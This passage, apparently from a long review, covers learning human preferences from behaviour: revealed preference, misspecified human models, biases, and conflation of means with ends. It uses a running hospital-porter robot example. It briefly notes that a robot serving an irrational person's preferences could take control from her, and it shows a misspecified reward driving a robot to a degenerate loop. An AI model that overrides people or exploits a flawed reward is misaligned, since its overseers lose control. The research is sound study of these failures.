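A more recent paper, *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, argues that the constraints philosophers have taken from decision theory can't separate what a person believes from what she values. Lewis and Davidson relied on Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which a person's preferences determine only the product of how probable she thinks something is and how much she values it. The porter's penalty of 4 for passing the ward could mean that she is certain patients are asleep there and gives waking them a badness of 4, or equally that she thinks there is one chance in ten and gives it a badness of 40. The difference doesn't matter on an ordinary night, but if the robot knows that the ward is full, she would want it to walk up to four extra minutes to avoid the noise on the first interpretation, and up to forty on the second.

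Other versions of decision theory separate the two quantities, but each has a drawback. Leonard Savage's requires the person to have preferences about impossible options, such as an act with the same result whether or not a meteorite has wiped out humanity. James Joyce's adds facts about which of two things she thinks more likely, which her choices don't reveal. Richard Bradley's adds preferences between conditional statements. Somebody might prefer "if there's chicken, there will be white wine" to "if there's beef, there will be beer", but no choice of dinner would show it. Each theory therefore leaves the interpretation open, demands more than real people can satisfy, or needs information that the observer can't get. The paper's standard is that physical facts must determine everything a person believes and wants, and a robot on a night round could manage with far less.

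### What economists can learn from choices

Economists had hoped to avoid the question. In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to remove utility, which nobody could measure, from economics and work only from observed choices. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that in the resulting theory of *revealed preference*, a preference ordering is only a formal way of representing choices. Choices can be consistent or inconsistent with one another, whatever the motive behind them. The porter's choices are consistent under both B and C.

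Amartya Sen examined revealed preference in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and became one of its leading critics. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) argued that economists should abandon the notion. He thought its defenders had turned a reasonable wish for testable theories into a ban on mentioning what people think.

The main objection concerns beliefs. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) gives the example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi will probably be wrong about what Sam does at the next meal. Johanna Thoma, a philosopher who defends a form of the theory, suggests describing the options as the person believes them to be. On this view Sam chose avocado cream, and the porter under C chose the only open route. Thoma would include any feature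 that would change the person's choice if they believed it was absent. Beck replies that these are the features the person's preferences respond to, so Thoma is still relying on motives under another name. Whoever is right about economics, a learner that follows Thoma's advice must find out what the porter believes, which the porter's route doesn't reveal.

Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, argue that choices alone can't reveal what people want, even if people are perfectly rational. Someone who always chooses cake over a painful death might still be happiest if the death were imposed on her, provided that she dislikes it only when she has a choice. Her choices can't rule this out, because they only show what she prefers when she is choosing. Economists dismiss the possibility with an assumption they rarely state. Köszegi and Rabin conclude that everyone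 in the field relies on assumptions that behaviour can't test, and that economists may as well pick ones that allow for mistakes.

They use bets to find the mistakes. Suppose a woman sees a fair coin land heads six times and then bets on tails, even though a correct bet on heads would give her a better chance of a prize than a correct bet on tails. If she only wants the money, she must believe that tails is more likely. After six tails, she makes the opposite bet. The gambler's fallacy, the belief that the other side is due, is a far more plausible explanation than a taste for betting on change. An economist who knows she makes this mistake can learn what she wants from her other choices. If, after six heads, she asks for blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads, she probably likes blueberries more, because she chose them for the outcome she thinks is more likely.

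The same method could separate B from C. The hospital asks the porter for the highest price q, between 0 and 1, at which she would bet that the shorter corridor is shut, then draws a price r at random. If r is below q, she wins a pound with probability 1 − r if the corridor is shut. Otherwise, she wins a pound with probability r if it is open. If she thinks the corridor is shut with probability P, her chance of winning is P(1 − r) with the first bet and (1 − P)r with the second. The first is better exactly when r is less than P, so her best answer is q = P. Her answer will be close to 1 under C and close to 0 under B.

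This method improves on watching her walk, but it assumes that she would rather win a pound than not. Köszegi and Rabin rightly call a similar assumption "painfully reasonable". If the porter preferred not to win, her bets would be as misleading as her detours. The method also works best for beliefs that the economist can check against the facts. If the porter overestimates how much noise bothers sleeping patients, somebody has to measure how much it does bother them before the economist can identify her mistake.

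### Assumptions that could break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann also conclude that a learner needs what they call *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that it can't get these from observation alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions would let a learner infer the rest from data.

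Two assumptions would help considerably in the porter's case. If people usually serve their own goals better than chance, we can rule out the anti-greedy and reversed explanations. If a porter with years of experience knows which corridors are open, we can also rule out C. But the second assumption is false exactly when C is true, and a learner that treats it as certain will never correct it, however long it watches.

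Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison seems a little loose, because what the porter wants is a fact about her. The word "normative" applies better to deciding which of her actions count as mistakes, since that decision determines when a machine may overrule her. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert, a learner that assumes people are always rational will conclude that the buyer wanted it, while one that allows for manipulation can attribute the purchase to the advert. But a learner that treats too many actions as mistakes is also dangerous because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, the robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person.

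Cognitive science could supply some of the assumptions as probabilities. Suppose a survey finds that one porter in a hundred is wrong about which corridors are open. If the learner starts with odds of 99 to 1 for B over C, the probability of C after three detours is only about 1.5%. But each detour slightly favours C, because under B she would lapse about one night in eight, and she hasn't. After 37 detours, C becomes more probable than B. If the penalty for passing the ward is instead 10, she would almost never lapse under B, and C would need more than 13,000 detours to become the more probable. She is unlikely to make that many in her career, so the odds taken from the survey would in practice decide between B and C.

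So good statistics about people can work well if the model of their choices is about right. Owain Evans and colleagues used this approach to infer people's preferences together with particular biases, such as looking only a few steps ahead. It depends on the learner considering the true bias, and experiments with biased demonstrators show how much can go wrong when the learner doesn't. The statistics also rely on judgements about what counts as a bias. Researchers could call the effect of social security numbers a bias only because they already agreed that such numbers shouldn't affect what people will pay for chocolate.

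*Resource-rational* models are meant to derive the biases instead of listing them. They treat a person as making the best use of limited time and mental effort, so that many apparent mistakes turn out to be sensible shortcuts. Such a model could explain why the porter under C never checks the corridor. If checking takes a minute, and she thinks there is a 5% chance of finding a route that saves two minutes a night, checking is worthwhile only if she expects to use the route for more than ten nights. This makes C more believable but doesn't settle whether B or C is more likely, and it adds another unknown, the time and effort that checking takes. Armstrong and Mindermann think these models are a promising source of probabilities for planners. However, they think the approach would be extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

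### Looking inside the head

Two explanations may fit the same behaviour but describe different processes in the brain. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game in which opposite goals lead to the same move. Alice has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is playing very confidently. She decides to stay in. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the winning pair.

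If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could check whether it estimates its chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. The engineer would have to be sure that a variable named "cards" represents the cards, and a brain has no named variables. To find the part of the porter's brain that represents a closed corridor, researchers would have to see what is active when she meets one, which assumes that she recognises it correctly at least some of the time.

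This still assumes much less than knowing her goals in advance. Evidence that she compares the two routes before setting off would count against the explanation that she is indifferent, which requires no comparison. If researchers could identify her belief about the corridor, they could tell B from C without waiting for her to behave differently.

### Whether the worst cases matter

It seems unlikely that anyone will ever build a robot that thinks porters want to wake patients. Almost any sensible assumption about people rules out the reversed explanation, and designers make such assumptions whether or not they notice. Acting on the greedy explanation is no more dangerous than copying the porter. Christiano accepts that goal inference works in narrow domains, where people behave nearly rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. His example is driving from one place to another.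 He doubts that the method would work for designing a city or running a company.

The porter's round is as narrow a task as driving, yet C causes trouble there. It is an ordinary mistake that a sensible designer could easily overlook, and it sends the robot past the ward. The hospital can test for it without much effort by putting up a notice that the shorter corridor is open and seeing which way the porter goes the next night. If she reads the notice and still takes the longer corridor, C is probably wrong.

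## How badly do wrong assumptions about people distort the result?

A learner can't tell a person's goals from her mistakes by behaviour alone, so it has to assume a model of how people behave, and every such model is partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that data from real people differs detectably from data generated by the standard models. They call such a mismatch *misspecification*.

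Some wrong assumptions are harmless until circumstances change. The porter takes the longer corridor on 19 nights out of 20. A learner that assumes an α of 1, and counts each minute of walking as 1, estimates her penalty for passing the ward at 4.9. If she is only half as consistent, with an α of 0.5, the same record implies a penalty of 7.9. Both penalties are greater than the two extra minutes of walking, so the robot correctly takes the longer corridor. But if building work made the detour six minutes longer than the short route, the porter would still take the detour, while the robot would go past the ward.

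### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate consider a learner with unlimited data that assumes one behavioural model while the person follows another. The learner infers a reward function that would produce the person's policy if the assumed model were true. They ask which mismatches still lead to a correct reward function, meaning one that has the same best policies as the person's real reward function or, by a stricter standard, ranks all possible policies in the same order.

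| Model the learner assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong α |
| Maximum entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

Suppose a porter takes the better corridor on 60% of nights, however much is at stake. A learner with the Boltzmann model will estimate her penalty for the ward at 2.4, whether it is really 3 or 300. It correctly infers which corridor is better, but not how much she cares about avoiding the ward. A learner that assumes she is always optimal will infer that the corridors are equally good, because she takes both.

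The Boltzmann model's advantage is guaranteed only if people choose the best action more often than any other. A porter who cares only about speed but wrongly believes the shorter corridor is shut takes the longer route every night, so the guarantee doesn't cover her.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. An earlier proof by Skalse and Abate, in 2023, covered only a learner that must get the best policies exactly right. They presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct result, but left the question for later work.

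### When a slight error is enough

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in the opposite order. Two reward functions picked at random are usually about 0.5 apart. If the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, the reward function it infers can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one. This holds for all three standard models of behavior, except in environments where actions make no difference.

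The cause is potential shaping, the bonuses and penalties that cancel out along a path. Suppose the porter's discount factor is 0.90, the learner assumes 0.91, and a candidate reward function adds 910 points for entering the laundry and subtracts 1,000 for leaving at the next step. With the learner's discount factor these cancel, because 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0, so the learner can't use the data to rule out the addition. But with the porter's real discount factor the visit is worth 910 − 900, or 10 points, and she should walk up to ten minutes out of her way to make it. If the learner's error were ten times smaller, numbers about ten times larger would have the same effect. The learner is unlikely to match a person's discount factor exactly in practice, since published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary a good deal.

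Wrong assumptions about the dynamics cause similar trouble. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function might give 1 point for each of these moves. Another might give −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Both average 1 point for trying to go right, so they produce the same behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where the agent always goes straight, the first makes it go right and the second makes it go left. A learner that assumes the wrong floor can't tell which reward function it should have inferred. Their theorem covers any error in the dynamics, even in a single transition.

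They also prove that a small error in the observed policy can reverse the result. If the porter's penalty for the ward is 2.01, a Boltzmann-rational porter takes the longer corridor on 50.25% of nights. If it is 1.99, she takes it on 49.75%. The two penalties rank the corridors in opposite orders, but an observer would need about 40,000 nights to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. Excluding people with such weak preferences doesn't remove the problem in general, because a reward function can contain large numbers that cancel and leave only a slight preference.

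Skalse and Abate conclude that designers should be cautious about using IRL to find out what people want, and should examine the reward functions it produces. That seems right, but this analysis, like their result about new environments, covers only the worst case. A learner with any preference for simple goals wouldn't infer that the porter values entering the laundry at a thousand points.

### When a better model gives a better answer

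Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether improving a behavioural model reliably improves the goals inferred with it. They represented the goal as a list of numbers, θ, and measured the error in the inferred goal as the squared distance between the inferred numbers and the true ones. They measured the behavioural model's error as its *KL divergence* from the person's real behaviour, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

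Their first result is as bleak as Skalse and Abate's. For any set of recordings of continuously varying actions, and any assumed model, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred goal is badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person is strongly attached to the actions in the recordings, each within a tiny interval. It is as if the porter had a fixation on walking at exactly 1.4163 metres a second, the speed she happened to be walking at when the engineers filmed her. The fixation hardly affects her overall behaviour because the interval is so narrow, but it accounts for everything the learner has seen.

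Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, and their main result rules her out. They assume that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, this means that once an action has started to become less attractive as θ rises, it never becomes more attractive again. The expected error in the goal then satisfies

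E[ ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where θ* is the true goal and θ̃ the inferred one. The average is over the situations the person actually meets. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the squared error in the goal.

The strength of this guarantee depends on c. Suppose the porter takes the longer corridor on 95% of nights, and the learner's model, given her true penalty of 4.9, predicts 97.5%. The learner will infer a penalty of about 4.4, which is close. The theorem guarantees an error of no more than about 1.4 if the engineers know that the penalty lies between 0 and 6, but if they know only that it lies between 0 and 10, the bound rises to about 16, which is more than the whole range. The guarantee is weaker because c has to allow for a porter with a penalty near 10, who would hardly ever take the shorter corridor, so the learner could infer almost nothing about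 her exact penalty from her behaviour.

The condition can also fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues give the example of a nine-square grid where going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

For a person who misjudges the dynamics or discounts too steeply, they show that the error in the model grows at most in proportion to the size of the mistake. With the person's real discount factor β* and the assumed one β̃, the limit on the KL divergence is

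2 |A| R_max × |β̃ − β*| / [ (1 − β̃)(1 − β*) ]

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. For the same small mistake, this limit is about a hundred times looser near a discount factor of 0.99 than near 0.90. Patient people are harder to get right, because a slight error about their patience affects rewards a long way ahead.

### The experiments

Hong and colleagues first tested this on three small grids. A simulated person could pass squares of lava to reach a distant goal worth 3 points, or stop at a nearer square worth 1. The learner had to infer the value of the goal. Moves failed to go as intended 30% of the time, but some simulated people underestimated this and took too much risk to reach the goal. Others were short-sighted and settled for the nearer square. In both cases, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally to the error in the learner's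 model of the person.

They found the same in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from the flights of simulated pilots. Some pilots misjudged how strongly the engines pushed, and others had stopped training too early, like people still learning the game.

Finally, Hong and colleagues recorded ten real people playing a simplified version of the landing game. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had flown far enough sideways. A learner that assumed they were near-perfect pilots would therefore place the landing pad too close to where they crashed. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then gradually changed the learner's model from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. The inferred pad position improved steadily as they did so, with no sign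 that a small remaining error in the model could ruin the inference.

This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The learner's model improved by mixing in the behaviour it had to predict, whereas a real research programme might fix one bias and leave another in place. The imitation also pooled all ten players into one, and in every experiment the learner had to infer only a single number.

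### Why the two sets of results don't conflict

Much of the difference comes from that single number. If the only unknown is where the landing pad is, no candidate reward function can include a thousand-point bonus for visiting the laundry. Hong and colleagues assume that one goal fits the data better than any other, and set aside the ambiguities that remain even with perfect demonstrators. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, and their theorems rely on those same ambiguities. They acknowledge that restricting the candidates might avoid some of their negative results, provided the candidates still include the true reward function.

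The two groups also measure error differently. By Hong and colleagues' measure, the goals of the porters with penalties of 2.01 and 1.99 are only 0.02 apart. By Skalse and Abate's measure, the goals are as far apart as possible if the two corridors are the only options, because they rank the corridors in opposite orders. A robot that confuses the two goals always picks the worse corridor, though the difference is equivalent to a hundredth of a minute's walking. Skalse and Abate are right that a small difference in the numbers can reverse a robot's choice. Hong and colleagues' measure fits better when the numbers have a meaning, such as minutes of walking.

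Neither result guarantees how well a robot will perform after it moves to a new building. Hong and colleagues give no limit on how badly it might perform there, because some environments magnify a tiny difference between the inferred goal and the true one. The danger therefore depends largely on how much the designers already know about the form of the goal. An engineer who only needs to estimate how strongly a porter avoids passing a ward can tolerate a rough model of the porter. According to Rawat and Rust, the model of route preferences that Google fitted to its Maps data has 360 million parameters, which leaves far more room for errors that nobody notices.

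The same dispute has come up in Bayesian statistics. Hong and colleagues cite Owhadi and colleagues (2015), who showed that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, and Sprungk (2020), who found that inference is stable when similarity is measured differently.

### Putting known biases into the model

The most direct remedy is to build a known bias into the model. Most IRL assumes that people discount the future by the same factor at every step, but Skalse and Abate cite much research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward r that is d hours away is worth r/(1 + kd) for some constant k, so its value falls steeply at first and more slowly later. Owain Evans and colleagues built an approximation of this into goal inference in 2016.

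It lets people change their minds as a temptation gets closer. Suppose the porter values the time saved by the shorter corridor at 2 and assigns a penalty of 4 to waking the patients, but feels that penalty only two hours later, when they complain. With k at 1, the penalty at the junction is discounted to 4/3, or about 1.3, so she takes the shorter corridor. Three hours earlier, the saving was discounted to 2/4, or 0.5, and the penalty to 4/6, or about 0.67, so she intended to go the long way.

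A standard learner that sees only her route will infer that she cares little about the patients. It also couldn't explain why she might ask a colleague at the start of the shift to lock the shorter corridor, because someone with a constant discount factor never needs protection from her own later choices. A learner with the hyperbolic model can treat the request as good evidence that she wants the ward quiet. The formula doesn't determine which of her two preferences the robot ought to serve.

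People are also sensitive to risk. Most methods assume that a person finds a guaranteed five-minute delay exactly as bad as an even chance of no delay or a ten-minute one. Singh and colleagues (2018) developed a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) that accounts for sensitivity to risk.

Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan tested many models from behavioural psychology in their 2021 paper *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference*. According to Skalse and Abate, the paper confirmed that a wrong model of the person can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves. Hong and colleagues report the paper's more surprising finding, that a learner which knows the type of irrationality can infer the goal better from an irrational demonstrator than from an optimal one.

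The porter example suggests how. If she is perfectly rational, one detour shows that her penalty for the ward is at least 2. Suppose instead that she is short-sighted and gives the ward only half weight because it comes near the end of the trip. She makes the detour only if half her penalty exceeds 2, so the same detour shows that the penalty is at least 4. But her short-sightedness doesn't always help the learner. If she takes the shorter corridor, the learner can conclude only that the penalty is at most 4, whereas the same choice by a rational porter would have shown that it is at most 2. And a learner that wrongly thinks she is short-sighted will overestimate the penalty.

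### Inferring beliefs along with goals

Rawat and Rust describe people as maximising expected reward given their beliefs about what their actions will lead to. In Bellman's equation, the porter's choice therefore depends on the probabilities she believes, p̂(s′ | s, a). A learner that uses the true dynamics p instead will put her mistakes down to her preferences.

Psychologists have found, for example, that people overestimate their control over chance events. Hong and colleagues represent this *illusion of control* by raising each true probability to a power n and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the hospital lift takes one minute 70% of the time and nine minutes otherwise, an average of 3.4 minutes. If n is 3, the porter believes the lift is quick 93% of the time and takes 1.6 minutes on average, so she chooses it over a ramp that takes 2.5 minutes. A learner that models her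 choice with the true probabilities will infer that she dislikes the ramp enough to accept a route that averages 0.9 minutes longer, and its robot will avoid ramps in every building where it works.

In 2018 Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine had a learner infer the person's own model of the dynamics from behaviour. Hong and colleagues report that learning this model explicitly made the inferred rewards more accurate. To separate the belief from the goal, such a learner needs information beyond the choice it is trying to explain. This could come from errands where the porter's purpose is already known. If she takes the lift even when her only instruction is to be as quick as possible, her dislike of ramps can't be the reason, and the learner can correct its estimate of p̂ before it interprets her other trips. This assumes that she holds the same belief about the lift on every errand.

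Luca Viano and colleagues (2021) proposed a less ambitious approach for designers who know that the dynamics may be wrong but not how. Their algorithm is meant to be more robust to such errors without identifying them.

### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn them from demonstrations of several similar tasks. They learned the behavioural model and the reward function in separate steps. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, they would first estimate the porter's planner and then use it to infer her goals.

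The method avoids the impossibility result for learning goals and biases together only if its first step has a starting point, such as tasks with known goals or an initial guess that people are nearly optimal. It also assumes that the bias is the same across tasks, but a porter might be short-sighted about walking and very careful about drugs. Hong and colleagues say the results show that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult, and Skalse and Abate mention significant practical challenges.

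A model that learns people's biases still needs assumptions about what stays constant between tasks, and these may be as hard to check as a bias taken from a psychology textbook and written in by hand.

### Options the person never had

A learner can also be wrong about what the person could have done, as with the corridor that the cleaners had locked. Suppose a service lift would get the porter to theatre in one minute without passing the ward, but her pass doesn't open it. A learner that assumes she could have used the lift will infer that she dislikes it, and its robot will never take the best route, even if its own pass opens the lift. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied errors of this kind, which they call *choice set misspecification*, and Skalse and Abate report that such errors can be catastrophic in some cases.

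The opposite error, leaving out an option the person had, does less harm in a simple choice. If the porter passed up a third corridor that the learner doesn't know about, her choice was still better than the alternatives the learner does know. The same holds in the Boltzmann model, where removing an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged. The learner misses some evidence but doesn't infer a preference she doesn't have. So designers who are unsure whether a person could have taken an option would often do better to leave it out.

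A person's abilities matter as much as the options open to her. A driver who can't reverse a trailer will go round the block, and a learner that assumes everybody can reverse one will infer that she prefers the longer route. Hong and colleagues mention a similar problem in robotics, where people steer a robot arm clumsily because they don't know the interface, and the robot infers the wrong goal.

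### People who are still learning

All these methods treat the person's policy as fixed, but a porter in her first month is still finding out which corridor is better. Suppose she picks at random for ten nights and then takes the longer corridor 95% of the time. After 30 nights she has taken it on about 24, and a method that pools all the nights will estimate her penalty for the ward at 3.4, when the correct value is 4.9. After 300 nights the estimate rises to 4.7, because the ten random nights are then a small share of the data.

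Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, work out when this recovery is certain. They consider two kinds of person. The first is a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss per night, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. Each night, the machine can simply predict that the corridor she took last time is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these predictions exceeds her own by at most 1.

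But in general the machine can't learn anything more from her. A porter who always takes the longer corridor, from the first night onwards, has no regret whether that corridor is much better than the other or only equally good. The machine observes the same behaviour in both cases, so any strength of preference it infers will be wrong in at least one of them, however long it watches. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that knowing only the best action may not be very useful, since a robot in a new environment needs information about how the other options compare.

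The second kind of person is Boltzmann-rational about her current estimates of the rewards, and these estimates approach the truth over time. Here the machine can use the share of nights p(a) on which she has taken each action, and infer

R(a) = (1/α) × [ log p(a) − average of log p over all actions ]

plus a constant that fixes the zero point. If she learns fast enough, the average error then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T over T nights. In their main example, most of the remaining error comes from the machine's difficulty in reading her choices, and less from her own ignorance.

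The limit gets looser as she takes her least favoured action less often. If she takes the shorter corridor one night in twenty, the limit is about ten times looser than if she took each corridor half the time. The authors also concede that the Boltzmann model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, since under it a person eventually estimates every reward correctly but still chooses partly at random. They prove their results but don't test them on real learners, though Hong and colleagues' results with half-trained lunar pilots suggest the same conclusion.

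### People with different levels of skill

Some hospital porters are better at the job than others. One common approach gives each demonstrator a separate α, so that the learner gives more weight to the consistent ones. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, object that methods that seek the most probable reward function tend to reward whatever people do often. If most of the porters are new and keep getting lost near the laundry, the learner may wrongly infer that they want to be there.

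They drop the probabilities and use limits instead. For each demonstrator k, the designers state a number εᵏ, the most that this person's behaviour could fall short of the best possible. The learner keeps every reward function under which that is true:

best achievable total reward − demonstrator k's total reward ≤ εᵏ

It then keeps only the reward functions that pass this test for every demonstrator. Suppose the only unknown is w, the penalty in minutes for passing a ward, and the hospital says that each porter's choices are at most the equivalent of one minute worse than the best available. One porter makes a detour of four extra minutes to avoid a ward, so w must be at least 3. Another, on a different trip, passes the ward rather than make a detour of six extra minutes, so w can be at most 7. Together, these choices limit w to between 3 and 7 without assuming that either porter chose the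 best route.

Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of remaining reward functions. Kim and colleagues prove that the set must shrink if the new demonstrator does enough things that nobody else has done and is skilled enough for εᵏ to be small. They also prove that the truly best behaviour is close to optimal under the remaining reward functions if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves nearly as well as possible. The same holds when nobody is close to optimal, provided the demonstrators are varied enough that every badly wrong reward function makes at least one of them look worse than the designers said. Kim and colleagues also construct cases where two standard methods, one based on maximum entropy and the other on ranking the demonstrators, still have a large error even though the guaranteed error of their own method is arbitrarily small. Their experiments on a grid and on fine-tuning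 a language model supported the theory.

The method still allows useless answers. A reward function that is the same everywhere passes every test, so Kim and colleagues need extra rules to exclude it. The method also still depends on an assumption about people, which is now expressed in the limits εᵏ. If the second porter's choice was really three minutes worse than her best option, w is 9, and the learner has permanently ruled out the correct value. Setting all the limits generously avoids this, but then the learner rules out very little. To know how far a porter falls short by her own standards, the hospital would already need a fair idea of how much she minds the noise.

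## Which inferred goals are wanted for their own sake?

Alice has an AI assistant that learns her tastes from her choices. One day she chooses vegetables over ice cream. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe two explanations. Alice may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them because she thinks they are good for her. A helpful assistant would cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

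Alice makes no mistake in either case, and the assistant is right that she wants vegetables, but it doesn't know whether they are a terminal goal or an instrumental one. Similarly, a learner could correctly infer that the hospital porter wants the ward quiet and still be wrong about why.

### How a means comes to look like an end

People choose things both for their reward and for their value, which includes what is likely to follow. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) use chess as an example. A player protects the queen only because doing so helps them win, so the right reward function gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. A learner that watched players protect their queens might wrongly give the queen a reward of its own.

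A popular way of learning rewards from people's choices makes this mistake likely. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or a game, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. The learner then looked for rewards that would explain the answers, assuming that

P(first clip preferred) = σ(total reward in first clip − total reward in second clip)

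This is the Boltzmann model applied to two clips, with the logistic function σ turning the difference in their rewards into a probability. The formula doesn't account for what happens after a clip ends. If someone prefers a clip because it ends with the trolley at the theatre door and the porter about to deliver it, the learner can explain that preference only by assigning reward to something in the clip, such as the trolley being at the door.

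Marklund and colleagues call this mixture *conflation*. A learned reward function r̂ conflates reward and value if some rescaled version of it is a blend of the two:

c r̂ + k = (1 − δ) r + δ V*

Here r is the true reward function and V* is the value of each state to someone who acts as well as possible. The positive number c and the constant k allow for differences in units and zero point. The *degree of conflation*, δ, is greater than 0 and at most 1. When δ is 1, the learner has completely mistaken value for reward. Marklund and colleagues don't discount later rewards, and they judge a policy by its average reward per step. They define a state's value as the total amount by which future rewards are expected to exceed that average.

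### The trolley that never arrives

Their main example has three states and two actions, *move* and *stay*. It is abstract, but it fits the porter's job well if we suppose she waits in the stores for orders, takes each trolley to the theatre door and then delivers it.

| State | Reward per step | After "move" | After "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state: waiting in the stores | 0 | 1% chance of the theatre door, otherwise still waiting | Still waiting |
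| Instrumental goal: at the theatre door | −1 | Delivery | Still at the door |
| Terminal goal: delivery | 20 | Back in the stores | Back in the stores |

The best policy is to always move. On average, the porter then spends 100 steps in the stores, one at the door and one delivering. Each round earns 19 points in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. The worst policy is to go to the door and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

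Suppose a learner gets every reward right except that it assigns the door a reward of 1 instead of −1. Under the learned rewards, a full round earns 21 points in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while standing at the door earns 1 per step. A robot that maximises the learned reward will take one trolley to the theatre and stand outside with it forever. Under the true rewards, it averages −1 per step, the lowest possible.

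Even a much smaller error would make staying look best. If the other rewards are correct, the door's reward only has to exceed about 0.2, which is 1% of the reward for a delivery. This threshold corresponds to a degree of conflation of about 6%.

Marklund and colleagues' first theorem generalises this result. Any conflation, however slight, leads to the worst possible average in this example if the terminal reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. A more valuable delivery makes matters worse because the door's value comes from the delivery that follows, so it rises too, while the robot can still deliver only about once in 102 steps. If a delivery were worth 2,000 points, about 1% conflation would be enough to produce the worst average.

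They identify two properties that make an environment this sensitive. Some states, like the delivery, offer a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. Others, like the theatre door, have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their own reward is well below average.

### What the learner gets from short clips

The second theorem shows how a learner could arrive at such a reward function. It assumes that a person judges a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends, while the learner uses the standard formula, which leaves out that value. If each pair of clips shows two possible single steps from the same state, the comparisons link all the states together, and the learner has unlimited answers, then the reward it learns for each state is the state's value plus a constant, which is complete conflation. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and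 value.

The third theorem applies this to the three-state example. If the terminal reward is above a certain threshold, a robot trained on the learned reward function always ends up with the worst average, whatever the chance of leaving the common state. When that chance is 1%, the threshold is only just above 1. In the porter's case, the learner would rate the door 18.6 points above the stores and a delivery 19.8 points above them. The door's rating is then almost as high as a delivery's, and the robot can be at the door at every step.

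Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, reach a less worrying conclusion from a different model of how people choose. They suppose that people judge a clip by *regret*, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. The standard method then learns the *advantage* of each action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

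The advantage is zero for the best action in each state and negative for any other. A robot rewarded with the exact advantage keeps the same best policies. At the theatre door, moving on has an advantage of 0 and staying has one of about −1.19, so the robot delivers the trolley. In practice, learned advantages are approximate. If the errors add up to a positive total around some loop of states, the robot may keep going round it.

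If both clips start in the same state and outcomes are deterministic, the two models predict exactly the same choices, because they differ only by the value of the starting state, which cancels. The conclusions differ mainly because of what the learner can reward. In Marklund and colleagues' theorems, rewards belong to states, so a robot gets the same reward for staying at the door as for arriving there. If rewards belong to actions, the learner can reward moving on and penalise staying.

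### Stuck at the top of the ladder

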